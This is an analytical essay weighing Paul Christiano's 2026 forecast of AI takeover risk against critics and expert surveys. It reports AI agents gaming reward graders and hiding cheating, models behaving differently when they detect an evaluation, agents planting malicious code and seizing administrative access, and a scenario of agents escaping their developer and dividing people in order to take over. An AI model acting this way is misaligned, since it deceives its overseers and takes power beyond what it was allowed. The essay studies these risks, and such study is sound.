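His other answers suggest a rough value for the first-year risk. He gave superintelligence a one in three chance of arriving within a year. According to Patel, he also thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control it. Multiplying one third by an even chance of losing control gives a first-year risk of about 17%, which leaves a risk of about 23% in each of the next two years. If the first-year risk is instead 20%, the risk is 21% in each of the other two years, and the apparent jump almost disappears.

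Some reports presented the interview as a rise from 4% to 10% in two months, which may overstate the change. "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" sounds like an order-of-magnitude estimate, and 4% would also fit that description, since it is four times 1% while 10% is only two and a half times 4%. Christiano did become more worried during the autumn, but the two figures don't show by how much.

In November, Christiano gave no unconditional probability of a takeover within three years. If the three-year odds rose in the same proportion as the one-year odds, which correspond to a change in probability from 1 in 25 to 1 in 10, his September estimate of 15% would now be about 32%. This is only an extrapolation, but it shows how far below 50% his overall estimate could be.

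Several news stories dropped conditions from Christiano's forecast. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) kept one, that AI companies "fail to take proactive steps", but this is looser than what he said. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, applied the odds of about 50% to "the next year or so" and credited Christiano with someone else's 20% estimate.

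*OpenAI Board Member Tells Audience an AI Accident Is the Most Likely* (Dellinger, 2026) correctly attributes the estimate to Buck Shlegeris, head of the safety organisation Redwood Research. He put the chance that misaligned AI stops people from living normally within a year at "maybe 20%", whether through death, enslavement or side effects such as a major war. This covers much more than a takeover, so it doesn't make Shlegeris twice as pessimistic as Christiano. Dellinger also quotes Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, who was "very worried" that people might no longer control their future within 3 to 12 months. Lifland was reacting to new evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. Christiano cites this evidence too, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

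A year without a takeover will be only weak evidence against the 10% estimate. After a safe year, someone who now finds 10% and 1% equally plausible should still think there is a 48% chance that 10% is the better estimate.

### From gamed rewards to superintelligence

Christiano's argument starts with reinforcement learning, which companies use to train AI agents. It strengthens whatever behaviour earns the most reward, and an agent can earn reward by doing the task well or by fooling the grader. If training leaves the agent wanting reward, or something that correlated with reward during training, it has a motive to hide evidence of cheating and to gain control over anything that could lower its score, including the people who grade it.

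Christiano thinks the incidents of 2026 show that this is more than a theoretical possibility, which is how researchers had long treated it. In Toronto, he gave the example of Mythos 5 trying to slip malicious code into a public project during AISI's test. He said the agent "ran into humans as an obstacle" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

The incidents clearly show agents cheating and deceiving to complete a task, which supports the first half of this step. They offer less support for the second half, that agents would want lasting power over people, because none of these agents is known to have pursued it. Christiano responds that the same motive would lead a far more capable agent to seek more power, because it could get it. This is plausible, but nobody can test it on existing models.

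Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports Christiano's warning that models can notice a test and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants. So developers' tests may not catch bad motives, and running more tests helps only if the model fails to recognise some of them. As models improve, a clean result therefore becomes weaker evidence of safety.

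The near dates come from the next step, in which AI takes over improving AI. Christiano reports OpenAI's prediction that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. His own range is several months to several years. He thinks that after full automation, algorithms could improve more in six months than they have in the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. That would be roughly 18 times the normal pace, similar to the pace *AI 2027* gives for the summer of 2027. He calls the evidence for such an intelligence explosion very uncertain.

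Christiano's timelines used to be longer. The notes to Patel's earlier 2023 interview, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, describe them as "relatively modest", with 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, lists what changed his mind, including hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced in about a month. Christiano also cited METR's study of Anthropic's faster progress. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, quotes him as saying that the field has seen roughly what one might expect "shortly before something really bad would happen".

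Success in mathematics is impressive evidence of AI's ability, but mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof. Much AI research can't be checked this way. METR's study is more relevant, but it measured a doubling of the pace, not an 18-fold increase.

### Why companies might be unable to stop

Christiano thinks the leading companies could not safely pause if an intelligence explosion began to look dangerous, because they cannot keep their work secret. He told Patel that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic. They reached workplace chat or OpenAI's shared code, with enough access to extract most of the companies' work on algorithms.

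Christiano thinks one of the most likely routes to disaster begins with an American company building a very powerful model, seeing signs of misalignment and holding it back. A rival state could then steal the model, or the methods for building it, and continue development. The American government would have to choose between going ahead with something it considers dangerous and stopping while its rival continues.

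He therefore wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms now, until their security is good enough to make a later pause possible. In the lectures he described this as "not training GPT-7". He warned that AI development may already have reached the point where "our brakes are not good enough". He estimates that better security would take at least months, possibly 6 to 12. The earliest part of his danger period is also 6 to 12 months away, so a company that waits for clear warning signs may not have time to improve its security.

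Better security would not end the competition. Chinese open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones at hacking, so rivals can get close without stealing the newest model. But if AI progress ran at 18 times the normal pace, a lead of a few months could be the difference between today's models and superintelligence, and preventing theft would matter much more.

Christiano admitted that few people share his view. He thought a pause reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one.

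### What makes the loss permanent, and what hacking adds

The mathematician Olle Häggström summarises the takeover scenario in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026). It begins like the Hugging Face incident, but with much stronger agents. A swarm of agents inside an AI company gains control of the company's systems and copies itself outside the company. Billions of superhuman copies seize the computers that run the internet, then overthrow the American government.

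Christiano argues that human hackers could steal models and methods, which makes a pause harder. He also argues that AI hackers could take over their developer's machines and spread from there, and that the developer could then no longer shut them down. The early part of this scenario is the best supported, and the results on Zero Energy and the attack on Hugging Face make it fairly believable.

People could still recover from hacking alone by disconnecting data centres, cutting power and rebuilding systems from clean copies, though at great expense. The claim that the loss would be irreversible depends on superintelligence. In September Christiano wrote, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it" if people build it without more robust alignment. They would be trying to regain control from a system better than they are at almost everything, including predicting what people will do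 next.

He also explained why people might not use the physical means they still had to stop an AI system. The system could recruit human allies and turn groups with conflicting aims against one another. If a government tried to shut it down, ordinary people might not know whether they were seeing a rogue AI or a government or company abusing AI. That confusion would make it harder to agree to cut the power to data centres, and to do it quickly.

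This fills a gap in most accounts of AI takeover, but the evidence for it is much thinner than the evidence for hacking. An agent that invents a few accounts to sway one software maintainer, and fails, is far less capable than one that can paralyse a government. Superintelligence might well be able to do that, but then the forecast depends entirely on whether superintelligence arrives in time.

### Erdil's doubts about the speed

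In the November discussion with Kokotajlo, Ege Erdil said he also disagreed with Christiano, for the same reason. Erdil gives only a 10–20% chance of an intelligence explosion from better software alone within three years. For that to happen, AI researchers would have to keep finding improvements through many tenfold gains before the process stalled, and fit something like ten years of progress into six months. According to Patel, Erdil puts the chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 at around 20%.

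A 10–20% chance over three years is about 3–7% a year if spread evenly. Christiano's estimate of one in three for the first year alone is five to ten times higher, although it assumes that nobody slows down. If Erdil and Christiano had similar milestones in mind, Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation is close to what Christiano thought in 2023, so much of the dispute is about how far the events of the past three years should change a forecast.

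The gap is narrower for danger than for dates. If Erdil's 20% is right, and people would then have only an even chance of keeping control, the risk of losing it by 2029 is about 10%. Erdil would reject the assumption of an even chance. He doesn't expect AI to kill everyone, and he and Kokotajlo also disagreed about how reassuring it is that current models mostly seem nice. But Patel reports that both men thought the difference between 20% and 50% was not huge, and that a serious plan is needed at either figure.

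Erdil also made predictions that people can check sooner. He expects AI to be able to beat any video game on Steam and control robots to fold laundry at about human speed by the end of 2027. Superintelligence in 2027 would be much stronger evidence against his view of the pace of AI progress than a year without a takeover would be against Christiano's forecast.

The futurist Ramez Naam also argued in September, in Naam (2026), *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, that an intelligence explosion is not imminent. Noah Smith, who published that post, doubts in Smith (2026), *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, that the safety debate should centre on one. An explosion clearly does matter to Christiano's one-year figure, since today's models are nowhere near able to overpower a government and ordinary progress would probably not get them there by late 2027. Over three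 years, very fast progress without an explosion would have more time to get them there.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a different objection that would apply even if AI research did speed up. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes a system's capability, or what it can do, from its power, or its ability to change its surroundings. A model can become more capable in a laboratory within weeks, but they argue that it gains power only as people build products on it, learn to use them, rewrite rules and hand over decisions. With earlier technologies this took decades, and people do it most slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

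They expect serious faults to come to light early, because an AI system would have to prove itself in minor roles before anyone trusted it with important ones. They also argue that organisations can limit what a system may touch, monitor it and keep ways to shut it off without first solving the problem of giving it the right goals. They doubt that superhuman skill is possible in every field. AI can reach it in chess, but they expect AI to do little better than trained people at forecasting world events or persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right about persuasion, Christiano's account of how an AI would divide its opponents is much less convincing.

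Patel pointed out to Christiano that AI companies' revenue growth had slowed even though METR found that progress had doubled. This fits the view that capability runs ahead of its use.

The best reply is that gradual adoption protects people only from systems that need permission to gain power, and a system that can hack doesn't need it. In Christiano's scenario, the system is already doing research inside the company that built it and takes further power without permission, as OpenAI's agents took administrative access at Hugging Face. Those agents' faults had also come to light early, but the tests continued.

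But an AI with access to a country's computers would still not control the country, because people run its armies, factories and power stations, and an intruder on a network cannot simply command them. The objection is therefore weak against the early stages of the scenario but strong against the last, which is the one claimed to be irreversible. Christiano could answer that a superintelligence would find ways to get people to cooperate, or would soon not need them. Neither side has direct evidence, because nobody has seen a superintelligence.

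The philosopher Dan Williams is sympathetic to the sceptics and counts Narayanan among the responsible ones. But Williams (2026), *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, argues that their best arguments dispute only how fast and how far AI will change the world, not the direction of change. He finds none of the arguments he knows of decisive, so he thinks sceptics must allow that the people predicting superintelligence might be right. This doesn't defend a date of 2027 or 2029, since such a forecast depends on speed, but the warning could still be right if those dates are wrong.

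### The critics of Christiano's position at OpenAI

Several people who replied directly to Christiano attacked his conduct without disputing his numbers. Wilkins asked why researchers who believe their company's products could wipe out humanity don't spend every waking hour "ripping the wires out of the walls". Dellinger asked when a board member with these views should act, and noted that some of those raising the alarm work for non-profits, where urgency helps with fundraising.

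Safety researchers were harsher. In the comments under Christiano's September statement, one critic said they had resigned from Constellation, an AI safety research centre, partly over the appointment. The critic said that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano and the critic, to act with little integrity. Another pointed out that Christiano had never publicly mentioned signing OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement when he left in 2021. Christiano confirmed that he had signed the standard agreement, explained why he had kept quiet, and said he holds no OpenAI equity.

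Christiano defends joining OpenAI by saying that it could significantly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion". He wrote that joining did not mean he endorsed its safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour they can verify.

None of this is much evidence for or against the forecast, because a person can hold an accurate belief and act on it badly. If the board seat biases Christiano's public statements, it probably makes them more cautious. Some participants in the discussion thought he had already softened his tone as a director.

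Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model. One commenter replied that most of the danger comes from training a model and running it inside the company. Christiano's scenario also begins there, before any release, so halting a release, the committee's best-known power, could come too late.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly survey of AI news, endorsed most of Christiano's argument in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He found it remarkably close to what Christiano might have said in 2016, apart from the timing. This could mean that the theory has held up for ten years, or that Christiano reached his conclusion before most of the evidence was available. The forecast's dates are new and are based on the events of 2026.

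### Where Geoffrey Hinton agrees

Hinton, the Nobel laureate for whom the lectures are named, introduced Christiano in Toronto and shares much of his reasoning. He told the audience that superintelligence is closer than he had believed and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. Field quotes him as saying that "the central difficulty is that being intelligent and wanting what we want" are different things. He compared a person supervising a far more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising an extremely tough adult, and noted that there are few examples in nature of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one.

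He also accepts that AI research done by AI could set off an intelligence explosion. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September he joined Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, and scientists from OpenAI and Anthropic in warning about this and urging governments to act. The signatories described what "could" happen, so they did not commit themselves to Christiano's dates.

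In the reports of the lectures, Hinton gave no probability of a takeover within three years. His earlier estimates differ widely. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as calling a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years "a reasonable number" to give governments, and as putting the existential risk at "more than 50%" in April 2024. Hinton has said that the higher figure is his own impression and the lower one allows for colleagues who worry less, and he has described such estimates as gut feeling.

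Extinction within 20 years is also a different event from a takeover within three, so Hinton's figures neither confirm nor contradict Christiano's. They are not a second estimate of 10% by November 2027. Hinton supports the claim that people may soon build something they cannot control, but he has not committed to a date.

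## What surveys and expert panels say about the dates

Surveys can show how many other experts agree with Christiano and Hinton, but they help less with dates because most organisers did not ask for them. They asked whether AI would ever cause human extinction or permanently take away people's power, or whether it would do so by 2100. Only one of the main surveys since 2022 included a question about how likely people were to lose control of AI within ten years, and its respondents were American national security practitioners, not AI researchers. None of the headline results gives a year in which AI will be able to carry out a cyberattack unaided.

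### Losing control within ten years

The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed security practitioners between 30 April and 15 July 2026. It invited 350 people through professional networks and offered $150 to those who finished (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026, *AI and the Future of National Security*). Of the 111 who finished, 87% worked or had worked for the US government. The Future of Life Institute, which wants a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely, supported the project.

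Respondents estimated the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median was 33%, and 87% of respondents gave 10% or more. But the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%, with clusters towards both ends, so few were near the median.

It is unclear whether respondents were thinking of an irreversible loss of control. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues paraphrase the question and do not mention permanence. The Institute for Security and Technology's web page for the survey describes AI operating beyond human control "with no way to regain it". But the page also misreports the respondents' median probability of 33% as the share who expected this within ten years, so its description of the scenario may be unreliable too.

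Other answers suggest that many respondents had something milder in mind than a takeover. Only 40% saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing 10 million people by 2050. Respondents who gave a hostile takeover a one in three chance by 2036 would probably have put the risk of mass death higher. The median respondent also expected superintelligence in 2038, after the ten-year period ends. And 39% ranked people gradually ceding decisions to AI among their top three threats, so some of them probably counted slow dependence as a loss of control.

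The survey closed the day before Hugging Face announced its break-in, so the answers do not reflect the incidents of that summer. Respondents might give higher figures now. But Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that their sample probably contains too many people who already saw AI as an important policy issue.

Views on hacking were much closer together. Forty-two people, mostly cybersecurity experts, answered an optional part of the survey. Of these, 92% thought AI agents could already find software flaws on their own, 82% thought agents matched human experts on specific hacking tasks, and 57% expected AI to help attackers more than defenders. None was highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that went beyond its intended scope in cyberspace, and 48% thought whether they could depended entirely on how people had set the system up.

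### Losing control at any time

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys since 2016 of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the results of the latest one. According to Globaia's *How It Could Go*, a guide to AI scenarios, AI Impacts ran this survey in December 2024, and the median researcher gave a 10% chance of disaster, double the 2023 figure.

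In the 2023 round of its survey, which had 2,778 participants, AI Impacts asked how likely it was that advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 people who answered this version of the question, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean was much higher than the median because a minority gave very high figures.

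Permanent and severe disempowerment is close to an irreversible loss of control. But the question had no deadline, so researchers could answer 10% whether they thought disaster would come in 2028 or 2300. The result therefore neither supports nor contradicts a forecast for the next three years. The latest answers are also two years old, from before AI completed any of the simulated network attacks described earlier and before AI agents attacked real organisations.

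News reports often simplified the question too. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines from January 2024 about a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The 5% also covered futures in which people survive but are disempowered.

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on risks to humanity's survival, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* reports the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

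This question did not mention AI, so a nuclear war or a permanent dictatorship could count, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power. An AI used that way would be obeying somebody, so part of the 25% is not a loss of control over AI. Respondents also understood disempowerment differently. One did not count a future that human preferences still strongly influence, even if people as they are today no longer exist.

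### How wording changes the answers

Small changes in the wording of a survey question can move the forecast date by decades. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. Since an occupation consists of tasks, the date for occupations should not be later than the date for tasks.

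Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. AI Impacts asked half the respondents for the year in which a milestone would reach a given probability, and the other half for the probability by a given year. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) compares the raw answers. For the automation of all tasks, the median respondent asked for a year gave a 50% chance within 20 years. Among those asked for a probability, the median was 30% within 20 years and reached 50% only at 40 years.

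The question about disaster had the same problem. In 2023, some respondents were asked how likely it was that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or disempowerment. Their median answer was 10%, twice the 5% for AI advances in general, even though losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome. Others were asked about AI advances in general but only over the next 100 years, and their median was also 5%. Because the time limit didn't change the median, these answers are a poor basis for dates.

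These results are also a reason to be cautious about the doubling of the median from 5% to 10% between the last two rounds. People who are unsure tend to pick round numbers, and 10% is the next obvious choice after 5%. Concern has probably grown, but the doubled median does not mean that each researcher's concern doubled.

Adamczewski recommends reporting how widely experts disagree instead of a single year. He combined the answers about tasks and occupations and found that the middle half of experts put the probability of full automation by 2048 between 1% and 60%.

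### How the choice of respondents changes them

The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard answered nearly the same question as AI researchers surveyed in 2023. Before the event, the audience's mean answer was 50.5% and their median was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the researchers' median. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes much of this gap to who chose to attend, though the wording also differed slightly and AI had improved since the researchers' survey.

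The safety leaders were similarly self-selected, since people who think the risk is negligible rarely work on reducing it. One commenter on the results guessed that the invitees represented perhaps 30% of the thinking in their field. The organisers agreed that their sample leaned towards concern, but thought it still showed a wide range of views.

AI Impacts has a broader sample because it invites researchers based on their publications, not their opinions. But only about 15% of those it invited in 2023 took part, and a commenter on its announcement objected that those who replied might differ from those who didn't. AI Impacts found that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates, which is reassuring, but worried people within each group may still have been more willing to answer.

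*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical of explosive progress than staff at the leading companies. Company staff may know more about unreleased models, but they may also have taken their jobs because they already expected fast progress.

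### Forecasts of deaths, damage and cybercrime

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, avoids some of the vagueness by asking about events that people can count. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys the same people, including AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (described in its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*). The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of the ninth round, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

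One question was about a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than 10% of all people within five years. The institute had used almost the same definition in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. In the tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts exchanged arguments in teams, with prizes for good reasoning, according to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute. About 30 of the experts specialised in AI. The table gives median forecasts for both exercises.

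| Forecasters | Assumed AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | None stated | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | None stated | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. The institute describes the difference in risk as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the difference by 2030 is more than twelvefold.

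In 2022 the AI experts put the risk by 2100 at nearly six times the superforecasters' figure, and months of discussion did not close the gap. The sceptics argued that killing so many people would be extremely difficult to organise, that people would defend themselves, and that nobody would hand critical systems to an AI they saw as risky. The other side replied that an AI would have many possible methods and might need to succeed only once, and that people would hand over critical systems because doing so was efficient.

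No one can check a forecast for 2100 soon, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers. The five AI experts who did this best gave a median of 3%, rather than 12%. This may mean that better forecasters were less worried, though Hadshar notes that nobody has shown that this skill leads to accurate long-range forecasts, and five people is a tiny group.

None of these figures measures loss of control. AI systems could take over and leave nearly everyone alive, and a person could use an obedient AI to kill on a huge scale. The probability of a takeover could therefore be higher or lower than the probability of a catastrophe.

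LEAP also asked about a smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance by the end of 2050 and the median superforecaster 70%, compared with 35% among the general public. Experts and superforecasters both saw a one in four chance that the event, if it happens, would come by 2031. Multiplying the medians gives a chance of about 16% to 18% by 2031. Both groups most often expected it to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks.

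The botnet Amodei described, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage by September 2027, would be one such event. The panel gave all such events together a probability of about 16% to 18%, over a period more than three years longer. A typical panel member would therefore have to think such a botnet quite unlikely by September 2027. However, Amodei was predicting what AI would be capable of, while LEAP asked what would actually happen.

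The cybercrime forecasts are less dramatic than intelligence agencies' warnings. In 2025, victims told the FBI they had lost nearly $21 billion, up from $10.3 billion in 2022.

| Assumed AI progress | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| Rapid | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |

Reported cybercrime losses grew by about 27% a year between 2022 and 2025. The median expert's forecasts imply slower growth until 2031, at about 22% a year in the rapid AI progress scenario and about 14% in the slow one. If losses kept growing at the recent pace, they would reach about $87 billion in 2031. Experts saw a one in four chance of $93 billion or more in the rapid scenario.

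These losses are also a poor measure of autonomous hacking, because many respondents expected them to be caused by deception, such as fake videos and messages tailored to each victim. A criminal can make these with an AI system that can't break into a network.

### Turning a long-run probability into a yearly risk

A 12% chance by 2100 and a 10% chance by next November look similar, but they describe very different levels of danger. To compare them, suppose that the risk is the same every year. If the yearly risk is p, the chance of getting through n years without the event is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. That has to equal 1 − P, where P is the probability over the whole period, which gives:

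p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

The AI experts of 2022 gave a probability (P) of 12% for the 78 years (n) from late 2022 to the end of 2100. If the risk is the same every year, the yearly risk is 1 − 0.88^(1/78), or about 0.16%. Christiano's rough estimate of 10% for a takeover within a year is about 60 times as high.

| Forecast | Years | Yearly risk | 10% in one year is higher by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
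| Superforecasters, 2022: 2.13% for catastrophe by 2100 | 78 | 0.03% | 360 |
| AI experts, 2022: 12% for catastrophe by 2100 | 78 | 0.16% | 60 |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress: 1% for catastrophe by 2030 | 4.5 | 0.22% | 45 |
| AI safety leaders: 25% for extinction or disempowerment by 2100 | 75 | 0.38% | 26 |
| Security practitioners: 33% for AI outside human control in ten years | 10 | 3.9% | 2.5 |

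AI Impacts' 10% is missing from the table because a probability without a deadline has no yearly equivalent.

The events in the table differ, so the factors are only a rough guide. The security practitioners' estimates are closest to Christiano's, but they probably also had the mildest event in mind. A quarter of them put the chance at 75% or more over ten years, or at least about 13% a year, which is above his figure. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, commenting on the safety leaders' survey, put the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%, or 4.2% a year.

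A constant yearly risk is also an assumption, and the AI experts of 2022 did not share it. Their forecast of 0.35% by 2030 works out at about 0.04% a year, and their 5% by 2050 implies about 0.24% a year between 2030 and 2050. They considered the 2020s safer than the following two decades, so they differ from Christiano about the coming year by a factor closer to 200 than 60. Someone who expects superintelligence soon would instead put most of the risk in the next few years, and could accept 12% as the total by 2100 and still be very worried about 2027.

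A low yearly figure is not necessarily reassuring either. Globaia converts the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 into about 1 in 20,000 a year. It compares this with the 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of failure that people tolerate for a single existing dam, which would cause only a local disaster.

### Expert assessments without a probability

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio and backed by more than 30 countries, calls the likelihood and timing of a loss of control "unusually ambiguous". It also explains why dates for AI abilities are hard to set. It forecasts improvement in many specialised fields by 2028–2030, but notes that experts disagree about how much and how soon.

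Some abilities appear suddenly even while overall performance improves steadily. For instance, models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. Researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are, and don't yet know whether better methods will make them easier to forecast. A sudden jump in an ability such as hiding from defenders could bring a loss of control closer, and no one could see it coming from the overall trend.

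The report came out in February, before the summer's attacks, so its judgement that systems at the time lacked the abilities for a loss of control needs checking against newer models.

The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, have also consulted experts about hacking. Their report *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) covers how to measure risk and capability, how AI affects attack and defence, and what new threats arise when organisations use AI systems themselves. It is a written assessment rather than a poll, so it has no median to compare with those of the surveys.

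### How accurate the forecasters have been

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (24 October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more optimistic about progress than most, predicted that models would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult maths test, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

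The forecasters in AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) came closer. They expected AI to close most of the gap to the best human performance on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, during 2025. By May a model had passed the median human expert, so the forecast, which had looked bold at the start of the year, was on track.

Surveyed dates for human-level AI have also moved earlier. AI Impacts' date for the automation of all tasks fell from 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether such shifts reflect real learning or an old habit of placing human-level AI some 15 to 25 years away. The 2047 date fits that habit, since it was 24 years away at the time. More recent dates fit it less well because they are only about six or seven years away, though the people and definitions differ from those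 of AI Impacts. The security practitioners' median was 2032, and the safety leaders' was 2033 for AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy.

### Whether faster progress means an earlier loss of control

If most forecasters underestimated what AI could do, they may also have underestimated the danger. This argument is fairly strong for forecasts that assumed slow progress. Some participants in the 2022 tournament gave low risks partly because they doubted that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time. That doubt now looks much less justified, so their figures for 2030 deserve little weight.

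However, some forecasters still estimate a low risk when they assume that advanced AI will arrive. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that AI able to replace human labour had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

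The LEAP forecasts allow a similar calculation for the near future. Suppose an expert gave rapid progress by 2030 a 20% chance and slow progress 80%, ignoring anything in between. With the panel's median figures, her probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 would be 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 0.08%, or about 0.26%. If the events of 2026 persuaded her that rapid progress had a 60% chance, her probability of catastrophe would rise to about 0.63%. Even if she became certain of rapid progress, it would reach only 1%. To get near 10%, she would have to change her mind about whether people can control such AI, not just about when it will arrive.

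Safety leaders who expected human-level AI sooner also tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.25). Differences in dates account for only about 6% of the variation in those estimates.

LEAP's optimists and pessimists agreed that faster AI progress would still make an early loss of control more likely, because it leaves less time to prepare. Faster progress may also bring warning incidents sooner, and some panel members expected these to trigger protective rules before a catastrophe on that scale could happen. Such incidents occurred in the summer of 2026, and governments have so far responded mainly with inquiries, proposals and declarations.

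Todd's comparison should change forecasts of hacking more than forecasts of irreversible loss of control. It makes people who predicted rapid progress, including company leaders, more credible about what AI will be able to do. But no forecast of an irreversible loss of control has yet come true or clearly failed, so the comparison does not test anyone's judgement about whether AI systems will seek power or whether people could recover.

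### Where the groups agree

The security practitioners and the LEAP panel both treat AI-assisted attacks as a present or near-term problem. Most groups put the risk of losing control of AI too high to ignore, but their figures differ greatly, as do the questions they were asked. There may be more agreement about what to do. In a survey reported by Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. People can support that without agreeing on a date, since even a small chance of permanent disaster could justify it.

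| Group | Autonomous hacking | Irreversible loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| US security practitioners, 2026 | 82% of those answering on cybersecurity think AI already matches experts on specific tasks | 33% within ten years, though perhaps not irreversible |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | No date; 62% chance of a major AI-driven harm by 2050, with cyberattacks a leading cause | No figure; 1% for a mass-death catastrophe by 2030 if progress is rapid |
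| LEAP superforecasters, 2026 | No date; 70% chance of the same harm by 2050 | No figure |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | No date | 10% for disaster, with no deadline |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | No date | 25% by 2100, including causes other than AI |
| AI experts, 2022 | No date | No figure; 12% for a mass-death catastrophe by 2100 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | No date | No figure; 2.13% for the same catastrophe by 2100 |
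| *International AI Safety Report*, February 2026 | Timing of new abilities disputed | Likelihood and timing "unusually ambiguous" |
| **Extent of agreement** | Broad on AI's present skill at single tasks; unmeasured on the date of full autonomy | Broad that the risk deserves attention; none on its size or date |
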